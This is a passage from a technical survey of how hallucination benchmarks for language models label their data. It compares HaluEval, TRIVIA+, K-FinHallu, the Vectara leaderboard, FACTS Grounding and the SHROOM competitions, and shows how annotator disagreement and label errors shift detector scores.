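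A further experiment by Zhang and colleagues avoids the problem of labels assembled from smaller units by using about 10,000 summary sentences that people had labelled directly. The sentences came from TofuEval and a newer dataset, MSumBench. A language model split each sentence into claims, about five on average, and the same five judges checked every claim. The mean of a sentence's claim scores correlated better with the human label than the minimum did in all ten comparisons. For Qwen3-32B on TofuEval, the correlation was 0.47 for the mean and 0.34 for the minimum.

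The objection about noise applies here too, since a judge that is wrong about 15% of claims would wrongly flag at least one claim in more than half of fully supported five-claim sentences. The paper gives no error threshold for claims. A manual check covered ten sentences from each dataset that people had judged faithful but all five judges had flagged. Four of the TofuEval sentences and five of the MSumBench sentences contained a real error. One of these nine says that a resolution passed unanimously, while the source says only that "the ayes have it".

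TofuEval's procedure may also have made its labels more lenient. After the linguists had finished, Tang and colleagues reviewed the written explanations and removed false positives, presumably sentences wrongly marked as errors. Such a review can remove mistaken error labels but cannot add ones the linguists missed.

Asking the same annotators to label each sentence and the whole summary would show whether they average over errors or overlook them. Annotators who mark a sentence as unfaithful but still accept the summary are averaging, while those who mark every sentence as faithful have overlooked any error that a closer check finds.

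## Who assigns the labels and where the tested outputs come from

Because human annotators overlook errors, some designers insert the errors themselves. If a designer takes a correct summary of the clinic text and changes 2019 to 2017, they know the result is unfaithful without needing an annotator to find the error. Other designers collect errors that models make naturally but use a language model to label them. Both methods change the definition of hallucination in practice, either to the errors designers insert or to those the language model flags.

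| Method | Who writes the unfaithful output | Who decides the label | What the definition becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural errors, human labels | a model doing its usual task | annotators | guidelines for annotators |
| Injected errors | a person or model told to add an error | the designer, in advance | instructions for making errors |
| Natural errors, automatic labels | a model doing its usual task | an LLM judge or trained detector | a prompt, or a detector and a cut-off score |

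### How HaluEval made its errors

HaluEval has 30,000 injected errors, 10,000 each in question answering, dialogue and summaries. To make them, Li and colleagues gave ChatGPT a source, a correct output and examples of the errors they wanted, and asked for a version that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect". ChatGPT wrote two versions, one from a single prompt and one after receiving the instructions in stages. To make the benchmark harder, they then had ChatGPT pick the more plausible version.

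HaluEval's instructions for dialogue described three kinds of error. ChatGPT was to replace a name or other entity with a very similar one in 8,330 of the 10,000 replies, and with a dissimilar one or one of a different type in the rest. A dialogue hallucination in HaluEval is therefore a swapped entity. The instructions would not produce opinions or invented personal experiences, although these were the most common hallucinations in the audit of human replies. Li and colleagues call all three kinds of error "extrinsic", but the example is a contradiction. A user asks who directed *The Dark Knight*, and the reply names Steven Spielberg, although the supplied text names Christopher Nolan.

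For summaries, ChatGPT was told to add true information that the document did not support (2,614 cases), add false information (3,562) or contradict the document (3,824). The first type conflicts with the opening instruction, which asks for something factually incorrect. The example for that type is also confusing. The document describes a neglected chameleon that a dog walker found at Marl Park. The hallucinated summary adds that the park is in Cardiff, which the document does not mention, and treats as fact the document's suggestion that the owners abandoned the animal. But the "right" summary places the chameleon in Cardiff Bay, which isn't in the document either.

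In the standard dialogue test, the model sees the conversation and the reply but not the source passage, and is instructed to use world knowledge. The test therefore measures whether the reply is factual, not whether it is faithful to the source. The summary test does include the document, and ChatGPT's accuracy on it was 58.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Li and colleagues report that most of the summary errors ChatGPT missed were additions of true information. However, they count 3,106 of these misses and only 2,614 such summaries in the whole benchmark, so at least one figure must be wrong.

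Nobody checked the 30,000 labels by hand. Chen and colleagues point out that a model may fail to add the error it was asked for, and that the supposedly correct version may already contain one. Human annotators did label a separate HaluEval set of 5,000 ChatGPT responses to general requests, and found hallucinations in 977 (19.5%). But these responses had no source text, and the annotators could use a search engine to check them.

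### Injected errors that people check

Two benchmarks from 2026 add a human check. One of them, *Halluverse-M3* (Abdaljalil and colleagues), starts with human-written summaries of English conversations, plus translations into Arabic, Hindi and Turkish. A language model adds one error to each summary: a wrong entity, a wrong relation (such as the order of events) or an unsupported statement. Two native speakers per language then compare the edited summary with the original, without knowing which error the model was supposed to add. They either name the type of error or reject the edit. Agreement (kappa), averaged over this task and a question-answering one, ranged from 0.74 for Hindi to 0.83 for English.

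The check removes failed edits but also changes the mix of errors. Attempts to alter relations often produced ungrammatical Hindi and Turkish, so fewer relation errors remain in those languages.

A bigger limitation is that the annotators compare two summaries and never consult the conversation. In the formal definition, an output $y$ contains a hallucination if at least one of its statements is missing from the reference summary $y^*$:

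$$\exists p \in \mathcal{P}(y) \text{ such that } p \notin \mathcal{P}(y^*)$$

Here $\mathcal{P}(y)$ is the set of statements in $y$. Suppose output (e), "The Leeds clinic opened in 2019", is the reference summary of the clinic text, and the edited version adds that the clinic treats about 400 patients a month. This definition counts the addition as a hallucination, even though it is taken directly from the source.

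Detectors are also given both the correct summary and the one containing the error, and only have to identify the type of error. In ordinary use, they would have no correct summary to compare with. GPT-4o did best on the English summaries, with an accuracy of 80.2%, but it had also injected the errors, which Abdaljalil and colleagues acknowledge may have helped it recognise them.

*K-FinHallu* uses real Korean financial documents, but the conversations are simulated, with GPT-4o playing both the user and the assistant. For the test set, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each injected errors into the same 202 conversations. The benchmark has five types of hallucination:

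- **Contradictory:** the reply conflicts with the retrieved passages or an earlier turn.
- **Unverifiable:** the reply adds something that the passages do not support.
- **Irrelevant:** the reply does not answer the question, even if its facts are in the passages.
- **False refusal:** the assistant declines to answer although the passages contain the answer.
- **False acceptance:** the assistant answers although the passages lack the necessary evidence.

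To create a false acceptance, the designers keep a correct reply but replace the passages with similar ones that don't contain the answer, so the same reply now counts as a hallucination. Counting irrelevant replies and false refusals as hallucinations stretches the definition further. Output (e) is faithful to the clinic text, but it would be an irrelevant hallucination as a reply to a question about patient numbers.

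Four annotators, two of them finance experts, reviewed the test conversations and corrected them where necessary. *K-FinHallu* also examines natural errors. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the 404 faithful test items freely, and GPT-5-mini judged their answers. Experts also examined errors from a financial chatbot already in use. The table shows the percentage of hallucinations of each type.

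| Type | Injected (404) | Free answers (282) | Chatbot in use (224) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | 39 | 7 | 20 |
| Unverifiable | 19 | 5 | 37 |
| Irrelevant | 19 | 1 | 9 |
| False refusal | 13 | 67 | 5 |
| False acceptance | 10 | 21 | 29 |

The two sets of natural errors differ from each other at least as much as they differ from the injected ones. GPT-4o produced 186 of the 189 false refusals among the free answers, while Gemini more often answered without evidence. Designers therefore have no single natural mix to copy, and *K-FinHallu* describes its own mix as a controlled stress test. Still, a detector that is good at finding contradictions but poor at finding unsupported details would probably perform better on this benchmark than in the chatbot.

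How hard the errors are to detect also depends on which model injected them. GPT-5 caught 82% of the irrelevant replies that GPT-4o wrote but only 41% of Gemini's. GPT-4o tended to go off topic, whereas Gemini used a nearby fact from the same document. For example, Gemini was asked when the monitoring of preparations for a new rule would begin, and it gave the date the rule would take effect.

### Natural errors and human labels in TRIVIA+

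TRIVIA+ uses answers that models wrote without being told to make mistakes. Of its four sentence labels, only Contradicted and Not Mentioned count as unfaithful. Annotators use Supplementary for remarks that do not bear on the question, such as a statement that the answer is based on the model's understanding of the article, and only if no other label applies. Supplementary would probably fit output (d), "I love hearing about new clinics!", although that output is unfaithful under FaithDial's definition.

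The guidelines also let annotators look up general terms and concepts, but not facts about particular people, events or dates. One answer correctly describes Pete Docter as the chief creative officer of Pixar, but its label is Not Mentioned because the article does not give his job title. FaithBench's annotators might have called a similar addition benign. If an answer repeats a well-known falsehood from the article, the label is Supported.

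For the first third of the data, two annotators labelled each sentence. If they disagreed, two more labelled it, and if fewer than three of the four agreed, another two did. Chen and colleagues then used a statistical model to identify the least reliable annotators and removed them. For the remaining two-thirds, they had three people label every item. A majority vote decided each sentence's label, and the strictest sentence label became the label of the whole answer.

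Adding annotators only after a disagreement saves effort, but it does not catch mistakes that the first two share. After training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time and pairs who agreed were right 89% of the time, so about one in nine agreed labels was wrong. These errors are partly due to the length of the sources, which average about 9,300 characters, with the longest ten times that.

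### Why a classifier can score 99.6% on injected errors

Chen and colleagues compared detectors on TRIVIA+, HaluEval and RAGTruth using F1, the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. It also depends on how common hallucinations are. A detector that flags every answer has a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the share of answers that are hallucinated. Its F1 would be 67% on HaluEval, where half the answers are hallucinated, but only about 52% on TRIVIA+, where 35% are.

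Two of the detectors were Mistral-7B, trained on labelled examples from each benchmark in turn, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a prompt but no training examples. The table shows their F1 scores on question answering, in percent.

| Detector | HaluEval (injected) | RAGTruth (natural) | TRIVIA+ (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, trained on the benchmark | 99.6 | 67.1 | 66.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a prompt | 82.5 | 61.7 | 69.4 |

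The trained classifier was almost perfect on injected errors, but on TRIVIA+ it did slightly worse than a model given no training examples. The most likely explanation is that ChatGPT's made-up answers have a recognisable style, which a classifier can learn without comparing them with the source. When Chen and colleagues plotted numerical representations of the texts, HaluEval's hallucinated answers were separate from the correct ones, but the natural hallucinations in the other two benchmarks were mixed in with the faithful answers.

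HaluEval's instructions may have contributed to this. About half of its question-answering errors were meant to be too general or too specific, and ChatGPT could make them about five words longer than the correct answer. When the correct answer is only a word or two, the extra length could reveal the hallucination.

Part of the gap also comes from HaluEval having far more examples and much shorter sources, which average 344 characters. But the classifier's F1 was only 72.5% even on TRIVIA+ sources of under 1,000 characters, so length does not explain all of it. Human labels also contain mistakes, which a detector cannot predict by reading the source correctly. HaluEval's labels record which answers ChatGPT wrote on request, so a classifier that learns to recognise those answers can score nearly 100% even if some of the labels are wrong.

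The same concern applies to detectors trained on injected data in *K-FinHallu*. Training on automatically injected errors raised a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 45% to 86% accuracy on hallucinated replies, above GPT-5's 81%. The training and test documents came from different institutions, but GPT-4o had injected all the training errors and some of the test errors. A test on the chatbot's natural errors would show how much of the improvement carries over.

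Natural errors may not be representative either. FaithBench favoured summaries on which detectors disagreed, and HalloMTBench kept only sentences that had already caused a failure. Injecting errors has the advantage that designers can produce enough examples of a rare error to test whether a detector recognises it.

### Training on flawed labels

Human labels are expensive, so developers often train detectors on cheaper ones. To measure the effect, Chen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on TRIVIA+ with four flawed sets of labels and tested it against the clean human labels.

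| Training labels | F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Clean human labels | 66.3 |
| Labels from an LLM judge | 64.3 |
| Clean labels, except where a chosen annotator had disagreed | 63.8 |
| Clean labels, with some replaced by individual dissenting votes | 63.2 |
| Clean labels, with 15% flipped at random | 63.1 |

Every flawed set lowered F1, but only by two or three points. Random flips did at least as much damage as realistic errors, which tend to fall on difficult examples. Chen and colleagues describe realistic errors as more harmful in their introduction, but later acknowledge that they saw no significant difference. The test set has only 645 answers, so some of these small gaps could be due to chance.

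Flawed labels had less effect on detectors that use labels only as a few examples in a prompt. With three examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's F1 stayed between 68.5% and 69.2% whether the labels came from the clean set or one of the three flawed sets based on human labels.

### When an LLM judge supplies the gold labels

Errors in the test labels can do more harm. The LLM judge labelled only 74.9% of TRIVIA+ answers correctly. Chen and colleagues added three examples to the judge's prompt and tested this new version against the original judge's labels, which gave an F1 of 92.9%. Against human labels, the new version's F1 was 69.2%. The two versions use the same model and nearly the same prompt, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and the test scores those shared mistakes as correct.

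Two judges from different companies might share fewer mistakes, but the wording of the prompt would still matter, as it did when GPT-5.4's prompt was changed from one about faithfulness to one about factual correctness. Even so, automatic labels are the only practical option for a leaderboard that tests dozens of models on thousands of documents.

### The Vectara leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells tools for retrieval-augmented generation, has run a hallucination leaderboard since 2023. The leading models' scores had begun to bunch together, so in late 2025 it launched a harder version with more than 7,700 articles, up from 1,000. The articles, which Vectara keeps private, cover subjects such as law, medicine, sport and technology and are up to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long.

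The prompt requires each model to summarise each article in no more than 20% of the article's length, without inference or outside knowledge. Output (c), "The clinic treats nearly 5,000 patients a year", would therefore break the instructions, even though most summarisation guidelines would allow the arithmetic behind it.

HHEM, Vectara's own detection model, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries below that cut-off. An inference that the prompt forbids therefore doesn't raise the tested model's rate if HHEM still scores the summary at 0.5 or above.

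Vectara's leaderboard excludes refusals from the hallucination rate. The prompt gives models a set sentence to use if they cannot summarise a text, and the leaderboard reports separately how often they provide a summary. Suppose a model would hallucinate on 100 of 1,000 articles, a rate of 10%. If it refused 50 of those 100, its rate would fall to 50 out of 950, or 5.3%. Its answer rate would still be 95%, just enough to qualify for Vectara's chart of the 25 best models.

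The leaderboard also reports the average length of the summaries but does not penalise short ones, so a model could keep its rate close to zero by copying one sentence from each article.

At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Several larger models did worse. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Newer models have since replaced most of these. The rates were higher than on the old leaderboard, but Vectara attributes this to the longer and more difficult articles, so the increase doesn't show that models had become less faithful.

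Researchers at the company also worked on FaithJudge, an LLM judge described in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues). They developed it because of the limitations of existing detectors. FaithJudge is given examples of hallucinations that people have already labelled in other models' outputs for the same article. These examples help it match human judgements more closely than earlier automatic methods, but people must first label outputs for every article. The 2025 leaderboard uses HHEM instead.

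### FACTS Grounding and why the two scores differ

FACTS Grounding, which Google DeepMind launched in 2024, also uses documents of up to 32,000 tokens, but pairs each with a user request, such as a question or a request for a summary. Several LLM judges first disqualify any response that does not properly address the request, then check whether the document supports everything in the remaining responses. A refusal, or an answer too short to be useful, therefore counts against the model. The sentence labels in TRIVIA+ closely follow those of FACTS Grounding, and both use the strictest-label rule. Google has not released the models' responses, as Chen and colleagues note, so other researchers cannot relabel them.

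| | Vectara leaderboard | FACTS Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Task | summarise an article | carry out a request about a document |
| Labeller | one detection model | several LLM judges |
| Refusal | left out of the rate | counts as a failure |
| Faithful but unhelpfully short | counts as a success | counts as a failure |
| Main score | share hallucinated, lower is better | share supported and useful, higher is better |

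We cannot convert between Vectara's hallucination rate and the FACTS Grounding score by subtracting from 100. Suppose a model responds to 100 requests for summaries, and every judge and detector labels the responses perfectly. Eighty are faithful and useful, eight contain an unsupported claim, seven are faithful but too short to be useful, and five are refusals. Vectara's method leaves out the refusals, so the hallucination rate is 8 out of 95, or 8.4%. The FACTS Grounding score is 80%, and the remaining 20% includes the short responses and refusals as well as the unsupported claims.

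The two methods can rank models in opposite orders. A model that always copied a single sentence from the document would have a hallucination rate of about 0% on the first leaderboard, but on the second it would fail nearly every request that needed a fuller answer.

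## Why annotators disagree and how benchmarks record it

Suppose five people compare output (c), "The clinic treats nearly 5,000 patients a year", with the clinic text. Three label it unfaithful and two label it faithful. Most benchmarks would record only "unfaithful", which hides why the five disagreed. There are at least three possible causes:

- **A missed error:** the two who passed the sentence never thought about patients who come back, and would change their minds if someone mentioned it.
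- **Two readings:** "patients" can mean people or appointments. The annual figure follows from the text if it counts appointments, but not if it counts people.
- **Different rules:** all five noticed the same things, but two think a summary may do arithmetic and three think it may only repeat what the source states.

Each cause has its own test.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
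|---|---|---|
| Missed error | show the evidence to those who passed the output | they change their labels |
| Two readings | ask one person to write down every reasonable reading | the same person lists two, with a different label for each |
| Different rules | give everyone the same written rule and collect the labels again | the split disappears |

Discussion is a weaker test because it can end any of these disagreements. An annotator who missed an error may come to see it, but one with a defensible reading may also give in to a more confident colleague.

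After collecting labels, researchers sometimes work out why annotators disagreed. *VeriTrail* (2025), a study of hallucination detection, compared its researchers' labels with those of freelancers hired through Upwork. It used the researchers' label if a claim needed evidence the freelancers had not seen, if there was no majority, or if the freelancers had missed evidence or misapplied the instructions. The last reason combines two causes with different remedies, since clearer instructions won't help someone who overlooked a sentence.

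### Errors that one method finds and another misses

Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024), in *STORYSUMM*, tested how many errors people miss. They took 32 short stories by amateur writers on Reddit and had language models write three summaries of each, 96 in all. They then labelled the summaries in three ways:

- **By sentence:** three Upwork freelancers judged each sentence and explained every "unfaithful" label in writing. A summary failed if at least two of them marked the same sentence.
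- **By experts:** three of the researchers judged whole summaries, then discussed their disagreements until they were unanimous.
- **With suggestions:** GPT-4 listed possible errors, and three other freelancers judged these before labelling the whole summary.

To build the final labels, the researchers accepted every error from the first two methods and checked the third method's errors by hand. This gave 60 unfaithful summaries.

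| Method | Fleiss's kappa | Summaries flagged | Found, of the 60 | Found by this method alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By sentence | 0.85 | 35 | 35 | 2 |
| By experts | 0.27 before discussion | 43 | 43 | 4 |
| With suggestions | 0.23 | 65 | 50 | 6 |

The method with the highest agreement found the fewest unfaithful summaries. Its kappa measures agreement on sentences and the other two measure agreement on whole summaries, so the three are not directly comparable. Many researchers would accept labels with a kappa of 0.85 as reliable, but these labels missed 25 of the 60 unfaithful summaries.

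The experts all agreed on only 46% of the summaries before discussion and on all of them afterwards, but they still missed 17 of the 60, including 11 that the freelancers had caught.

Many of the missed errors are small. In one story, a man turns a woman down because he is devoted to his husband, and the husband adds, "Get lost, Karen". The summary says the first man calls her a Karen, and only the freelancers with GPT-4's suggestions noticed the error. In another case, a stray terrier hears a girl say "I'll see you tomorrow" and decides that its name is Tomorrow. Only the experts objected to a summary that describes "a small terrier named Tomorrow", but one could defend that description as the dog's point of view.

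GPT-4's suggestions also misled annotators. Of the 65 summaries flagged as unfaithful with the help of these suggestions, 15 were faithful according to the final labels. In one case, GPT-4 generated the argument that a character was not the victim of a curse because the curse was aimed at her father. The freelancers agreed, although the character says in the story that it cursed her too. A changed judgement therefore indicates a missed error only if the new evidence is correct.

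### Texts with more than one reading

*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023) examines ambiguous sentences in natural language inference. Individual annotators could recognise the ambiguity, and it explained much of the variation in their labels. An ordinary vote loses this information, because an annotator who sees both readings still has to choose one label.

*AmbiFC* (Glockner and colleagues, 2024) deals with the same problem in fact-checking, where a passage may support a claim on one reading but not on another. It relies on extensive crowdsourcing, so several people's votes can reveal an ambiguous case. Ding and colleagues offer VeriGray's Ambiguous label as a cheaper alternative, but the label works only if a trained annotator notices the second reading. They also point out that AmbiFC covers ambiguous language but not disagreement over outside knowledge.

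It is hard to say how often ambiguous wording makes annotators disagree. Fewer than 1% of VeriGray's sentences are labelled Ambiguous. In *SemEval-2024 Task 6*, Mickus, Zosa and colleagues (2024) had five crowd workers label each output in the SHROOM dataset. The workers split three to two on 29% to 32% of the outputs. The tasks differ, and SHROOM's splits can have any of the three causes. But either ambiguous wording explains only a small part of such splits, or trained annotators often overlook it.

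Some of SHROOM's splits must also be due to chance. If 20% of all potential workers would call an output unfaithful, a random group of five would still split three to two, in either direction, about 26% of the time. Mickus and colleagues acknowledge that larger groups might have produced clearer majorities.

### Disagreements about the rule

One FaithBench passage reports that a factory "was hit by another explosion" in July 2013, and a summary calls this the last explosion there. Two of the three annotators labelled the summary's sentence questionable. Ding and colleagues relabel it Out-Dependent because only outside information can show whether there was a later explosion. An annotator who assumes that a news report would mention the latest explosion might accept the sentence, while one who wants explicit support would not, though both have read the passage correctly. Checking for a later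 explosion would show whether the summary is true, but not which rule annotators are meant to apply.

Clearer instructions can reduce this kind of disagreement, as the ordered tests in CogniBench did.

### Agreement across benchmarks

The table collects figures for the three tasks. "Choices" is the number of labels an annotator could give each unit.

| Task | Benchmark or study | Unit | Choices | Annotators | Agreement |
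|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | AIS | reply | 2 | five per reply | alpha 0.76 |
| Dialogue | DialFact, verifiable or not | reply | 2 | crowd workers | alpha 0.49 |
| Dialogue | VISTA | claim | 5 | three linguistics students | alpha 0.83 |
| Summaries | Maynez and colleagues | word | 3 | three, trained | Fleiss's kappa 0.67 to 0.73 |
| Summaries | Cao and Wang | span | 4 | two | Fleiss's kappa 0.35 (BBC), 0.45 (others) |
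| Summaries | FRANK, error or not | sentence | 2 | three crowd workers | Fleiss's kappa 0.58 |
| Summaries | FaithBench | summary | 4 | two or three, mostly specialists | alpha 0.75 for the two clearest labels, 0.58 with "questionable" |
| Summaries | Subbiah and colleagues | sentence | 2 | three freelancers who passed a trial | Fleiss's kappa 0.85 |
| Translation | German study by Guerreiro and colleagues | translation | 2 per category | two professional translators | kappa 0.89 for full detachment, 0.45 for strong |
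| Translation, paraphrases, definitions | Mickus and colleagues | output | 2 | five crowd workers, untrained | at most one dissenter on about 70% of outputs |

*HalOmi* is missing because it has no independent second set of labels.

We can't tell from these figures which task is hardest to annotate, because the units, choices and annotators all differ from row to row. Comparisons within a single study, such as between the two figures for the German study, are more useful.

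### Why high agreement can mislead

Agreement depends on which items a benchmark includes. Suppose two annotators label 100 outputs and each uses the two labels equally often. They agree on 98% of the 80 easy outputs but only 50% of the 20 hard ones. Overall agreement is 88.4%, and kappa is about 0.77. If the designers drop the 20 hard outputs, agreement rises to 98% and kappa to 0.96, although the annotators' labels have not changed.

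Designers often drop hard cases. FaithBench dropped many sports passages, and Subbiah and colleagues removed stories that were too ambiguous for them to agree on. *VeriTrail* kept such cases, and alpha fell to 0.38 on claims where at least one annotator reported being unsure. Asking annotators to report uncertainty is therefore an easy way to find the difficult items.

Raw agreement can also be high because annotators accept nearly everything. In a preliminary test, Subbiah and colleagues asked four workers from each of two platforms to judge whole summaries. A summary passed if at least three of the four accepted it. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers passed 97% of the summaries, Upwork workers passed 64%, and the researchers passed 45%.

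Annotators can agree closely while following a bad rule. If they were told to reject any sentence containing a word that is not in the source, they would agree almost perfectly but reject most good paraphrases.

### Five ways to record a three-to-two vote

Suppose again that three of five annotators call an output unfaithful. A detector gives it a 0.6 probability of being unfaithful, and the benchmark counts any probability above 0.5 as a prediction of "unfaithful".

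| Way of recording the vote | Recorded label | Result for the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | unfaithful | correct |
| Discussion | whichever label the annotators settle on | correct if they settle on unfaithful, otherwise wrong |
| Discarding the item | none | not scored |
| "Ambiguous" label | ambiguous | depends on how the benchmark scores uncertain answers |
| Soft label | 0.6 | exact match |

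Under a majority vote, a detector that outputs 0.95 gets the same credit as one that outputs 0.6. If the benchmark scores the probabilities themselves, the choice of label can affect which detector scores better. With squared error, the penalty is $(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the detector's probability and $y$ is the recorded label.

| Detector output | Penalty with majority label, $y = 1$ | Penalty with soft label, $y = 0.6$ |
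|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.1225 |

The majority label favours the confident detector and the soft label favours the unsure one.

VeriGray's faithful-or-unfaithful score excludes Ambiguous sentences. In its ranking measure, the detector's 0.6 counts as "unfaithful". This adds half a penalty point for each sentence with a different label that the detector also flags, but nothing for the supported sentences it passes.

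The best method depends on why the annotators disagreed. If two of five annotators missed an error, the right label is "unfaithful", and a soft label of 0.6 penalises a detector that is rightly certain. If the output has two reasonable readings, a soft or "ambiguous" label makes more sense. If the annotators applied different rules, 0.6 mostly reflects who was recruited, since four strict annotators instead of three would have produced 0.8. Recording which rule each annotator followed would then be more useful.

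A soft label based on five votes is also imprecise. If 60% of all potential annotators would call an output unfaithful, the share who do so in a random group of five has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 5}$, or about 0.22, so a group could easily produce a label of 0.4 or 0.8.

### SHROOM

SHROOM, a 2024 competition for hallucination detectors, used both majority and soft labels. Its 4,000 labelled outputs consist of 1,500 translations into English, 1,500 definitions of words as used in example sentences, and 1,000 paraphrases. The organisers left out summarisation because they considered the annotation too unreliable.

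The five workers who judged each output were fluent in English but had no special training. Each answered a yes-or-no question about whether the output contained only information supported by a reference text. For translations, the reference was apparently a human translation into English, since the workers did not need to know the original language. The question does not cover omissions, so output (e) would pass as a translation.

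To check for careless work, Mickus and colleagues reviewed 200 labels from ten workers, including the five fastest. They judged every label sound, meaning that they could reconstruct a reason for it. But annotators who disagree can each have a reason. In one case, the label depended on whether "cigarette" covers anything a person can smoke or only tobacco.

The organisers ranked detectors by accuracy against the majority label. They broke ties by the Spearman correlation between each detector's probabilities and the share of workers who had flagged each output. In one track, participants could also access the models that had produced the outputs.

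| Track | Best accuracy | Its correlation | Baseline accuracy | Baseline correlation | Accuracy if nothing is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the models | 84.7% | 0.77 | 69.7% | 0.40 | 59.3% |
| With the models | 81.3% | 0.70 | 74.5% | 0.49 | 63.3% |

Mickus and colleagues point out that the top scores are consistent with guessing on the outputs where annotators split three to two. A detector that guessed on these outputs, which make up 30% of the total, and got all the others right would have an accuracy of 85%, almost the same as the winner's. But a detector that was right on 75% of the splits and 89% of the rest would score about the same. Distinguishing between these detectors would require separate accuracies for the two groups of outputs.

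The organisers call the correlation "calibration", but it measures only whether the detector puts outputs in the right order. If six outputs are flagged by zero, one, two, three, four and five workers, a detector that gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.92, 0.94, 0.96, 0.98 and 0.99 has a perfect correlation of 1, although it rates all six as almost certainly unfaithful and would misclassify three of them. A detector therefore earns no credit in itself for outputting 0.6 when workers split three to two.

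The two scores usually rose and fell together, but one team in the first track had an accuracy of 67.7% and a correlation of −0.43. Its labels were more accurate than flagging nothing would have been, but its probabilities tended to be lower where the reference probabilities were higher.

### Mu-SHROOM

In the next year's competition, detectors had to find the exact words that were wrong. *SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) describes Mu-SHROOM, which covers question answering in 14 languages and has no translation task. For each question, the organisers chose an answer by one of 38 language models, favouring answers that seemed to contain hallucinations. Annotators marked the characters that Wikipedia did not support. Most items had three annotators, but the Spanish test items had six, the Chinese up to six and the English up to twelve.

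The guidelines could cause disagreement. They define a hallucination as facts that the reference does not support, but also describe it as an answer being "more specific than it should be". They also tell annotators to mark only what must change to make the answer correct. Suppose the question is when the Leeds clinic opened, the reference says only that it opened in 2019, and the answer is "The clinic, which a charity runs, opened in 2017." An annotator using the first definition would mark both the charity and the year. One using the second might accept the year, because 2017 is no more specific than 2019. One following the marking instruction might leave the charity unmarked, because the question was only about the date.

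As in RAGTruth, annotators who agree on the error can still mark different characters. If $C_i$ is the set of characters that annotator $i$ marks, and $C_{\text{all}}$ is the set that at least one of the $n$ annotators marks, then

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|C_i|}{|C_{\text{all}}|}$$

Suppose three annotators mark "2017", "in 2017" and "opened in 2017". They marked 4, 7 and 14 characters, so agreement is 25/42, or about 0.60, although all three found the same mistake.

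To score detectors, Vázquez and colleagues keep the characters that more than half of the annotators marked, here "in 2017". If three of six annotators mark a character, it counts as not hallucinated. The overlap score is the number of characters marked by both the detector and the majority, divided by the number marked by either. A detector that marks only "2017" scores 4/7, or 0.57. They also calculate the Spearman correlation between the detector's probability for each character and the share of annotators who marked it. They rank detectors by overlap score and use the correlation only to break ties.

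The table shows the results for five of the languages, with the scores of the top-ranked detector in each.

| Language | Annotators per item | Agreement | Best overlap | Its correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 3 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Hindi | 3 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Chinese | up to 6 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Spanish | 6 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| English | up to 12 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

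The three languages with the most annotators had the lowest agreement, partly because of the formula. A character marked by only one person contributes a third to the average when there are three annotators, but a twelfth when there are twelve. Agreement rose when Vázquez and colleagues recalculated it with fewer annotators, but not enough to close the gap. The English and Chinese annotators were the only ones without a briefing session, and most labelled only about 20 items each. They may therefore have understood the rules less well, which could have lowered agreement further, though the Spanish annotators had a briefing and still disagreed a lot.

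The best English detector did better than the best Chinese and Spanish ones, even though the English annotators agreed least. Within each language, however, items with higher agreement tended to have higher overlap scores, although the correlation was only between 0.16 and 0.37. Finding the right evidence was also difficult. About half of the submissions retrieved reference texts, and these generally did better on both scores.

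The same detector can get very different results on the two scores. The Spanish winner's marks came closest to the majority's, but its probabilities were almost unrelated to how many annotators had marked each character. Another team's Spanish detector reached a correlation of 0.60 between its probabilities and those counts.

Some teams tried to reproduce the disagreement directly. The system in *CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), which won in Hindi, prompts several language models to play different roles and combines their annotations like those of a crowd. The models' disagreements are useful as soft labels only if they resemble disagreements among people, and models with similar training may all miss the same error. *SHROOM-CAP* (Sinha, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) describes a later competition in the series, which covers text about scientific publications in nine languages and again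 requires a yes-or-no answer.

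## How disagreement and label errors change scores and rankings

Some of a benchmark's gold labels will be wrong, no matter how it records disagreement. On those examples, a detector loses a mark for a correct answer and gains one for making the same mistake as the label. Random label errors lower scores but leave detectors in the same order, while errors that resemble the ones a particular detector tends to make can also change the order.

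### The ceiling that wrong labels impose

Suppose a share $e$ of a benchmark's faithful-or-unfaithful labels is wrong, and a detector is right about a share $p$ of the outputs. If the label errors are independent of the detector's mistakes, the two match when both are right, with probability $p(1-e)$, or both are wrong, with probability $(1-p)e$. The measured accuracy is therefore

$$m = p(1-e) + (1-p)e$$

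A perfect detector scores only $1-e$. The table shows the effect of two error rates that researchers have found in real benchmarks.

| True accuracy | Measured with 6.7% of labels wrong | Measured with 21.2% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.933 | 0.788 |
| 0.95 | 0.890 | 0.759 |
| 0.90 | 0.846 | 0.730 |
| 0.80 | 0.760 | 0.673 |

When a fraction $e$ of the labels is wrong, the measured gap between two detectors is the true gap multiplied by $1-2e$. A true lead of 5 points shrinks to 4.3 points with 6.7% of labels wrong and to 2.9 points with 21.2% wrong, which makes it easier to mistake for chance.

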